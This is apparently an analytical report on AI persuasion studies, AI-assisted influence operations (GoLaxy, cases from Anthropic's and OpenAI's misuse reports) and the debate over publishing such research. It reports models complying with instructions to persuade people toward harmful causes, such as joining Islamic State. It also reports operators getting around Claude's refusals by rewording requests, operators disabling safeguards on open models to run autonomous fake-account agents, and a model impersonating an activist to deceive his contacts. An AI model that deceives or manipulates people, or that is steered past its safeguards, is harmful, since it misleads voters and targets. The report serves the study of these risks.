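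Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Some models received the participant's own explanation of their view, and some also received details such as age, education and party. The team did not test personality scores of the kind Cambridge Analytica sold, but to have a large effect, those scores would have to help far more than a person's own account of what they think.

The persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the team had compared with two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it had to concentrate on facts. To test whether lying made a model more persuasive, the team told one to make things up. It made more false claims but persuaded no better. In its own summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI suggests that a model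 which has to produce many facts may run out of good ones.

That would mean the number of claims drives persuasion. Across the team's prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This explanation is uncertain because the correlation between claims and persuasion could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99, and a prompt that produces more claims also changes other things about a conversation.

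### Debaters, canvassers and voters

According to a 2023 review, early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested newer models against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments, first reported in June 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Hackenburg had also led the levers study.

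The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) |
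|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the position they were discussing, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

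The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume, and typing favors it. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared text or begin typing before the other person had replied, but the human persuaders in the study could not. They might also do better face to face.

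Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of false information they heard was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

For about eight hours, 43 debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their conversations had moved people, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their gain of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. If champion debaters learn so little from this coaching, an officer on a six-week course probably won't learn much more, and an operator would do better to use the software than to teach its methods to staff.

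In the last experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. However, participants had only just received the money, and when the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

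Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true remaining effect could easily be zero.

People's choice of president is harder to influence than their view on a policy they have barely considered. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, reports more than 5,800 participants. The effects were larger than those researchers usually observe from video advertisements. *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a Scaling Laws podcast with David Rand, one of the study's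 senior authors, gives a shift of 3 to 10 points among people who had favoured the other candidate. About a third of the shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

As in the levers study, the chatbots mainly offered factual claims. Rand warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that some of these were wrong, and that even accurate ones can mislead by what they leave out. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. They could be larger there, because knowing the AI's aim may have made participants more resistant, or smaller, because participants had agreed to listen.

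### A chatbot that people use for other things

The experiment on universal basic income by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence so far on how well AI persuades people who haven't agreed to discuss politics. The team built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for ordinary tasks such as trip planning and fact-checking. With some users, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this shifted a hypothetical vote by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single open argument.

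*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gives two reasons for the difference. Both fit a distinction that *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) borrowed from older work on public opinion. To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it.

The team chose basic income because it touches on jobs, money and automation, and they expected almost every user to come across it. After five weeks, only a third of users had. The team then gave every user a daily news story about the economy and a set of suggested topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

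People who received the message mostly did not accept it. Among those who heard the chatbot's side at least once, the estimated effect was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its case more than twice as often as those who gave it few, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak form of persuasion. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

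The covert effect was statistically significant only under the one-sided test the team had chosen in advance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no effect. But users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, which a company would have to weigh against a gain of 1 point.

A determined company could go further by training the model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, making it argue more forcefully, or slanting the sources it draws on. The experiment also provides little evidence about operators who don't own a popular chatbot. They can argue openly, but they first have to find people who will talk about politics with a stranger's chatbot.

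### From the laboratory to an electorate

The levers team call this problem perhaps the most important limit on their own results. Their participants were taking a paid survey at a computer and had nothing else to do for those nine minutes. Outside such studies, people rarely ask chatbots about elections. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterms, elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and 0.01% included requests for advice on how to vote.

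A rough sum shows how much this matters:

population effect = laboratory effect × share who take part × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose an operator offers a political chatbot to a million voters, and 2% of them hold a full conversation with it. Suppose also that a full conversation raises support for a candidate by 10 percentage points, and that a third of this effect remains on election day a few weeks later, as in the *Nature* study. Support among the million voters would then rise by 10 × 0.02 × ⅓, or about 0.07 percentage points.

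| Share who hold a full conversation | People who do so | Won over at first | Still won over on election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 670 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 33 |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million registered voters and offered them money to take part, but only 4,423 (under 0.1%) enrolled. Their study took weeks, so a single ten-minute chat might attract more people. But people who like talking about politics tend to be the hardest to persuade, and the calculation treats them as average.

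Headlines report the laboratory effect, but doubling it only doubles the result, while the plausible values for participation differ by a factor of 200. An operator with a mediocre chatbot and a large audience would therefore change more votes than one with an excellent chatbot and a small audience. Still, the 670 votes in the middle row exceed George W. Bush's margin in Florida in 2000, although the calculation assumes that the other side has no chatbot.

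### Whether a model will try

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures how readily a model tries to persuade. Any text that appears intended to shape someone's beliefs or intentions counts as an attempt, whether or not it works.

Kowal and colleagues wrote 600 statements in six groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. The model under test has to persuade a simulated user who starts out disbelieving the statement. Another model reads the latest message and decides whether it tries to persuade the user. The researchers checked such verdicts against human judgement.

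Many models tried to persuade users on subjects where they would have refused to help directly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, argued that the user should consider joining Islamic State. "Jailbreaking", which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, made such attempts more common. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so these results show that the models followed harmful instructions, not that they would recruit for terrorists unasked. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

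An operator learns less from this kind of test than from a trial on people. The test doesn't record which arguments changed anyone's mind, so the results contain no technique to copy. They show which models will comply, but an operator could find that out in a few minutes by asking the models. A developer learns more, because the results show the subjects on which its safeguards fail and need fixing.

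Tests presented as measuring only a model's ability to persuade can also measure its willingness. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models in October 2026. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, much lower than expected if all the tests measured the same thing. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

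Leaving refusals out of the scores would remove some of this disagreement, because a model that declines to play a con artist scores zero, just like one that tries and fails. The type of task also seems to matter. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation agreed neither with those tests nor among themselves. Eight reliable tests are too few to be sure of this pattern.

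A low score can therefore mean that a model is bad at persuasion or that it is good at persuasion but refuses, and a model that refuses becomes dangerous once somebody gets past the refusal. This is a problem for regulators because the European Union's code of practice has makers of the most capable models assess harmful manipulation, and a model could look safe or dangerous depending on the test its maker picks. A published ranking of persuasive models is also a poor guide for operators choosing a model. All nine tests were automated, so the result does not show that trials on people disagree as much.

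### What the studies release

Persuasion studies release several kinds of material, and some would help an operator much more than others. The table lists them from least to most useful.

| Material | What an operator would gain | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that AI persuades | A reason to try it | Public |
| The ranking of the levers | Less money wasted on methods that add little | Public |
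| Prompts | Wording that researchers have already tested | Public |
| Conversations with scores for how far each person moved | Raw material for training a persuasive model | AISI withholds nearly all of them |
| A trained reward model | A tool that picks persuasive replies | Not in the levers team's list of public materials |

The bare finding that chatbots can persuade people is of little use to an operator, because anyone can try a chatbot and form an opinion. The ranking of what makes them more persuasive is more useful. GCHQ's covert unit and the Canadian information officers in Latvia hardly measured their own results. Neither could have discovered that personal data adds less than half a point, because detecting so small an effect takes thousands of participants. An operator who believes the levers study can save the price of a voter database. Regulators can learn from the same result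 that a ban on political microtargeting would do little about this kind of persuasion, so keeping it secret would have deprived them of useful evidence.

The prompts in these studies are less dangerous than they look. The most effective one in the levers study told the model to use facts and evidence, and anyone who has read the ranking could write a prompt like that themselves. Velez and colleagues printed their covert instruction in full and described how they refined it, but they found that it hardly worked.

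Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from their 2026 experiments and withheld the rest, under an AISI policy against sharing transcripts. They explain that transcripts often contain personal data, and that transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects could be used to train persuasive models. For the levers study, the researchers cited only privacy. Their results suggest that the labels matter most. Training a model to imitate the most successful conversations produced no detectable gain, while using a reward model, which learns from failures as well as successes, did make a difference. The 24 published examples would therefore be of little use for training a persuasive model, though fifty thousand scored conversations might help.

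Their value to an operator would depend on the model the operator already has. The reward model added 2.3 points to open models that were fairly weak by the standards of 2026, and 0.6 to commercial ones. DeepSeek V3.2, a newer model that anyone can download, had no special training in persuasion. In a pilot by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation with it still moved people by 0.56 standard deviations. Most of the persuasive power is therefore available without help from persuasion researchers. The levers team thinks their method could be improved, because their reward model only chose between replies to the same prompt.

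An operator could also collect the data again. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 56,000 15-minute conversations would cost about £170,000 in participants' pay, plus the staff to run the trials. That might deter a fraudster or a small consultancy, but it would not deter a government that wanted a persuasive chatbot.

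## What AI-assisted influence operations have taken from research, 2010 to 2026

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells software for watching and steering online opinion, grew out of a research institute. This gave it easier access to researchers than GCHQ, which had to borrow a psychologist, or SCL, which had to find one with an old Facebook app.

### From research institute to company

GoLaxy's parent is the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) traces the company to a software laboratory that the institute set up in 1998. GoLaxy's usual founding date is 2010, but it was already advertising a public-opinion monitoring system on its website in 2009. Its example of a crisis that customers might want to catch early was the 2008 scandal over contaminated Sanlu milk powder.

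GoLaxy seems to be the commercial arm of the "Tianji Team", a group of researchers at the institute. GoLaxy's chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director and runs its network data laboratory. The researchers and the operator are therefore partly the same people, whereas with GCHQ or the Canadian forces it takes a document to show that the operator had access to the research.

Other Chinese firms have similar origins. Benson and Goldstein (2026) explain in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the academy trains people and builds institutes, then spins off companies that turn the work into products for the state. Most of the demand is domestic. In 2016 the central government required public bodies at every level to respond promptly to trouble online, and courts, hospitals and tax bureaus now routinely buy software that warns them of it.

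Cheng also co-wrote *StaticGreedy* (2013), an openly published paper on social networks that speeds up the greedy algorithm of Kempe and colleagues for choosing whom to tell first. It draws the random outcomes once and reuses them, so it needs far fewer simulations. Both an influence operator and a clinic promoting flu jabs could use the faster version.

Ohlberg does not connect GoLaxy's products to this or any other paper. The company's best-known product also relies on a different idea, designing a fake person for each target instead of finding the best-placed real people in a network. Although the institute's link to GoLaxy is well documented, any link between the institute's published papers and GoLaxy's products is a guess. Withholding the papers would have made no difference to GoLaxy, since its chairman had helped write them.

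### What the leaked documents describe

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of PDFs in Chinese. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted chunks of them into a language model to find out what they were. He then recruited Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt, who was sceptical at first. Goldstein and Benson have since made the files public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

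The documents describe a system that collects huge numbers of social media posts, builds psychological profiles of chosen people, and uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run fake personas designed to appeal to them. Each persona posts from a single device, with a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, because Western platforms have become good at spotting accounts run in bulk.

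Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. According to an analysis by the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab, summarised in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the system was meant to watch Taiwan's politicians, track opinion during its elections and run campaigns to divide its society.

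GoLaxy denied everything when *The New York Times* asked about the documents. While the newspaper waited for a response, pages began disappearing from the company's website, including a whole section on its relationships with government. The deletions suggest that GoLaxy wanted to keep something private, which could equally have been its customers or its personas.

Goldstein and Benson wrote that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational", in an essay quoted in the AI Incident Database. Firstpost reported that GoLaxy's documents describe influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but only data collection on Americans. A Lawfare podcast with the two researchers dates the operations to Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. GoLaxy cannot have used DeepSeek's models in Hong Kong then, because DeepSeek did not exist until 2023. Taiwan voted in January 2024, a year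 before the release of R1, the DeepSeek model that Ohlberg says such companies have been building into their products. GoLaxy therefore probably used mostly older tools for whatever it did in those two places.

Ohlberg is also more cautious about the personas. Researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found them at an early stage of development and saw no sign of sophisticated campaigns. Fully automatic systems seem to be mostly in testing. The company was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook. It was used to working alongside a censor, and in its documents it calls Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments".

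| Part of the system | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of public opinion | On sale since 2009, with named government customers |
| Profiles of American politicians | Examples in the leaked files |
| Operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan | Described in the company's own documents |
| AI personas tailored to one person | Early accounts found; no known campaign of any sophistication |
| Effect on anybody's opinions | None shown |

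The sales pitch resembles Cambridge Analytica's but adds a fake person to deliver the message. In the British trials, personal information about the listener barely made the chatbots more persuasive. A persona that befriends its target over several months might be more persuasive than a nine-minute chat, but the leaked documents contain no test of this.

### Nine operations that used Claude

The AI company Anthropic can observe some operators because they use its model, Claude. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The report rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads, not whether people believe it. The scale runs from Category One, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

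| Operator | Main uses of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts, scoring of journalists | Four |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Doctrine manuals, campaign plans, personas | Three |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for the United Nations, reports by a front group, files on critics | Three |
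| Supporter of the Awami League, a party in Bangladesh | Invented news for livestreams | Three |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish technology company working on Malaysia | Software for targeting voters and running fake accounts | Two |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling his contacts | Two |
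| Kenyan marketer | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| People working for Russian state media | Translation, editing, captions | None given |

The Russian operation in the Central African Republic got the highest rating largely because it had an FM radio station. Anthropic found that operators who already controlled a broadcaster generally had the widest real audiences. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

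These ratings probably understate what such operators could achieve, because Anthropic sees their work during preparation and sometimes closes their accounts before they gain an audience. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable or novel, so they are not representative even of the misuse it detected.

The Iranian cases come closest to using AI for strategy. The operators worked in or for a culture ministry organisation, a provincial propaganda office with a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. They had Claude write operating manuals, design personas, list targets and decide when to amplify messages. One of them produced plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks this planning would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office.

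The ideas behind the manuals came from Iran's official doctrine of "explanatory jihad", which makes spreading the state's account of events a religious duty. One operator told Claude that Iran's cultural attachés should be "not the narrator, but the director", meaning that foreigners should seem to tell the story themselves. American psychological warfare specialists would have recognised the idea in 1950, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the Iranians took it from them or from an academic journal.

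They did borrow the names of Western research institutions. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to the think tanks CSIS, Brookings and RAND, whose names were more useful for this purpose than their research.

The platform aimed at Malaysia was a commercial product that Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company. Its makers advertised it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". They used Claude to combine census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies and find where race, religion or royalty most divided voters. The platform also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site. Its dashboard let users set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister.

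Claude refused some requests, including one involving a document it identified as material for political defamation, and the operators then negotiated milder wording. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The dashboards recorded engagement in the millions, but the platform counted views that its own accounts could generate. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because it found no evidence that the material had reached genuine communities.

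### What these operators borrowed

Anthropic does not report the use of a persuasion study in any of the nine cases. The Malaysian platform sorted voters by constituency and social division, which a party organiser could have done without persuasion research. The network aligned with the Iranian opposition went further by analysing about 52,000 archived messages to write "psychographic" dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran. It also sorted people by age, occupation, politics and arrest history. This looks like the audience research that SCL sold to armies, but anyone planning to deceive a dissident would want much the same information.

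The operators mostly wanted labour from AI. The Bangladeshi operator's program, "fake_news_3.py", prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, written simply "so even village people understand". The Kenyan marketer supplied the political messages himself and had Claude turn them into tweets that looked spontaneous. He used the same template to promote retail brands. In his case, a civilian method clearly passed into an influence operation, but it came from ordinary marketing work.

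OpenAI exposed a similar pair of operations, run from Iran and Russia, in October 2026. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes invented journalists and a sham think tank. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented authors. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper. The operators used ChatGPT to revise their English. An editor who will print an unsolicited column may care more about clean English than about whether the argument follows recent persuasion research.

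### Requests for scale

The United States wants some of the same capabilities. Biddle (2025), in *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”*, reported on a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. For its psychological operations, the command wanted teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) with specialised roles "to increase the scale of influence operations". According to the document, the internet moves too fast for military staff to keep up, and such a program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

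A spokesman replied that humans would oversee any such system and that the command's online operations do not target the American public. The document is good evidence of what the command wanted in 2025, but it does not show that the command bought or used a system. In the quoted passages, the command asks for speed and volume, which a contractor could provide without making any single message more convincing.

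*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *The New York Times*) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had also run campaigns with very little human involvement. The operators downloaded Chinese open models, switched off the safeguards in most cases, and used the models to run hundreds of agents. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

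This account relies on security researchers and anonymous US officials, who have an interest in drawing attention to Iranian and Chinese campaigns. But the officials also called the campaigns crude, which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating the threat.

The operators got research in the form of software, since the models came out of years of published work on machine learning. That work was about how to make computers write and act. The report identifies no finding about how to change people's minds. Restricting the models would have done more to slow these campaigns than restricting psychology journals.

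### A model that has read the literature

In 2011, a GCHQ officer who wanted to use social psychology had to read a textbook or find someone like Dhami to summarise the research. An operator can now ask a language model, whose training text includes a great deal of published psychology as well as sales manuals and campaign blogs. If the model applies this material, a study the operator has never heard of can reach the operation.

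The best evidence for this route comes from a surveillance case in Anthropic's September report. A Chinese-speaking operator wanted to recruit informants who could get close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the approaches in the regional dialect and translated the replies. Claude also helped turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator also told Claude to play an Arabic-speaking "expert" and check the approaches for dialect, military vocabulary and the target's psychology.

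That last request is close to what JTRIG's staff wanted from Dhami. It shows that an operator has asked a model for psychological advice, but not that the advice came from published studies. Long before anyone ran an experiment on it, spy recruiters knew that people in debt are easier to bribe, and a model could have learned this from spy novels.

The Iranian manuals are weaker evidence. They show that a model can supply planning skills, such as turning a vague aim into a schedule with named tasks. An operator could get that help from a model trained on management writing but not on research about attitude change.

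The trials of chatbots give some reason to doubt that the literature adds much. In the British trials, two techniques from campaign research worked less well than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But a model given the plain instruction may already draw on the literature in ways that nobody can see.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of a model, one with the persuasion literature in its training text and one without, and comparing how persuasive they are. The experiment would be expensive, and researchers would struggle to remove findings that also appear in newspapers, advertising courses and self-help books. Until someone runs it, the claim that published persuasion studies make models better at producing propaganda is a reasonable conjecture.

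Investigators will also find this route hard to trace. Dhami left a list of references, but a chat log records only a question and an answer, not which training texts shaped the answer. Anthropic could at least read the logs in the Syrian case. When an operator runs an open model on its own machines, no AI company has a log.

### Producing content and persuading people

In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* warned that language models could help people seeking to influence opinion covertly run "highly scalable—and perhaps even highly persuasive—campaigns". Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* attributes the forecast to Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Language models have since made such campaigns highly scalable, but it is still uncertain whether they have made them highly persuasive.

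DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, published on 5 October, that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. She begins with cases from Anthropic's report, including the Iranian manuals and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to produce articles.

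Greater output is easily confused with greater persuasion because operators, and the companies that catch them, can count output much more easily than changed minds. Suppose a propaganda office replaces 50 writers with five and a language model, and goes from 100 articles a day to 1,000. Each remaining writer now produces 100 times as much. If the articles still get 300 readers a day in total, the office has saved 45 salaries but persuades no more people than before.

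One study has compared a real Russian operation before and after it adopted AI. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that the operation began to produce more articles on more topics. Participants who read articles from both periods agreed with them, and trusted the website, about equally. Wack, one of the researchers, had thought the extra volume might make the work sloppier. AI therefore made the propaganda cheaper to produce without making each article noticeably more or less persuasive. Because the researchers gave participants the articles to read, the study cannot show whether the increased output attracted more readers.

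Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that volume is itself the source of influence, and that political actors can shape attitudes without psychological profiles by generating large amounts of plausible information. The chatbot trials partly support this, since models that made more factual claims persuaded more. But in each conversation, those claims went to one person who had agreed to spend nine minutes listening. The French agency's experience suggests that a thousand articles on 70 websites that nobody visits have much less influence.

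Tadepalli (2026) says in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the laboratory results as a forecast, but it is weaker as proof that nothing is happening. Successful covert operators do not announce themselves, and a shift of half a percentage point would be hard to separate from the other reasons people vote as they do. The covert chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* had an estimated effect of about that size, and the researchers needed more than 3,000 participants to look for it.

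Some operators may not be trying to persuade. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studied invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spread by a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. The researchers tracked the stories from social media into Google searches to measure whether the campaign changed what people talked about. A trial that measures opinions before and after would miss that kind of success. An operator with this aim would also have little use for most persuasion research, because a story can get people talking without convincing them.

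In trials, a long, open conversation with someone willing to listen works best, but few known operations have attempted anything like it. The network aligned with the Iranian opposition came closest. It had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

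## Publishing or withholding persuasion research, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it, partly because propagandists might use it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared uses, which include misleading news articles, impersonation, and mass-produced abuse and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the training data and training code.

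### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, four outside institutions studied the larger models under a legal agreement or through a restricted connection, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. The small gain from the last increase in size made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for jihadism, white supremacy, Marxism or anarchism.

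OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged that rate too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would catch 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 human-written ones.

OpenAI's staff monitored online forums where people organise disinformation. They found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people showed little skill. The staff thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. Public warnings about misuse can therefore prompt people to consider it. The staff could not see what governments were doing.

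OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 could not have lasted much longer. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a similar model to show that withholding was futile. A student in Munich also copied GPT-2, but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that two other groups held back their own large models, so OpenAI's example had some influence. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

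Nobody can show that delaying the full release of GPT-2 prevented any harm, because OpenAI saw no clear misuse before or after it. The delay gave researchers time to study detection, but they found no reliable method. By 2026 operators could download far better models, and some used them to run hundreds of fake accounts. The case is also little evidence about withholding persuasion studies, since OpenAI published its findings and withheld the model.

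### When publication helps attackers more

OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the lessons of computer security apply to AI. They compare how much publication would help people misuse the research with how much it would help others prevent that misuse. They leave out the ordinary benefits of science, so a study could fail their test and still deserve publication.

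Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers. They deliberately exclude the argument that another researcher would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This deals with the problem that the psychologists whose work reached GCHQ could each truthfully say that their own paper made no difference. The drawback is that a careful team may withhold something a rival publishes a month later.

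Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they follow research at all, whether they would still need to find money, staff and data to apply it, and how easily defensive knowledge can be used for attack. For instance, a propagandist can rewrite an article until it passes a public detector of machine-written text.

The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For a persuasion-trained chatbot, this probably means a small consultancy. A large government could run its own trials, and a lone fraudster could do little with a research paper, though he could use a finished model.

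The framework applies the same questions to defenders, about what they already know and can use, and adds three more: how many people will start working on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to spread.

Software does well on these last two questions, because programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair out automatically. Locks do badly on both, as in 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Social habits can be even harder to change. People can hardly stop recognising each other by voice, even though criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

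Susceptibility to persuasion is harder to fix than a software flaw. The chatbots in the British trials persuaded mainly by offering factual claims, and people should remain open to persuasion by facts. Most existing defences restrict the means of delivering persuasion rather than making people harder to persuade. Platforms can delete fake accounts, and AI companies can block operators from their services.

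Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They give no way to weigh the factors against each other, so two reasonable people could assess the same factors and disagree. Publishing persuasion findings seems to give little help to either defenders or influence operators, because defenders have few fixes to make and most known operators have made little use of the findings.

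### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments there over four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as people including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In their instructions to the models, the researchers falsely claimed that the users had consented.

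The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told their users in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that this advice was not binding. The university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

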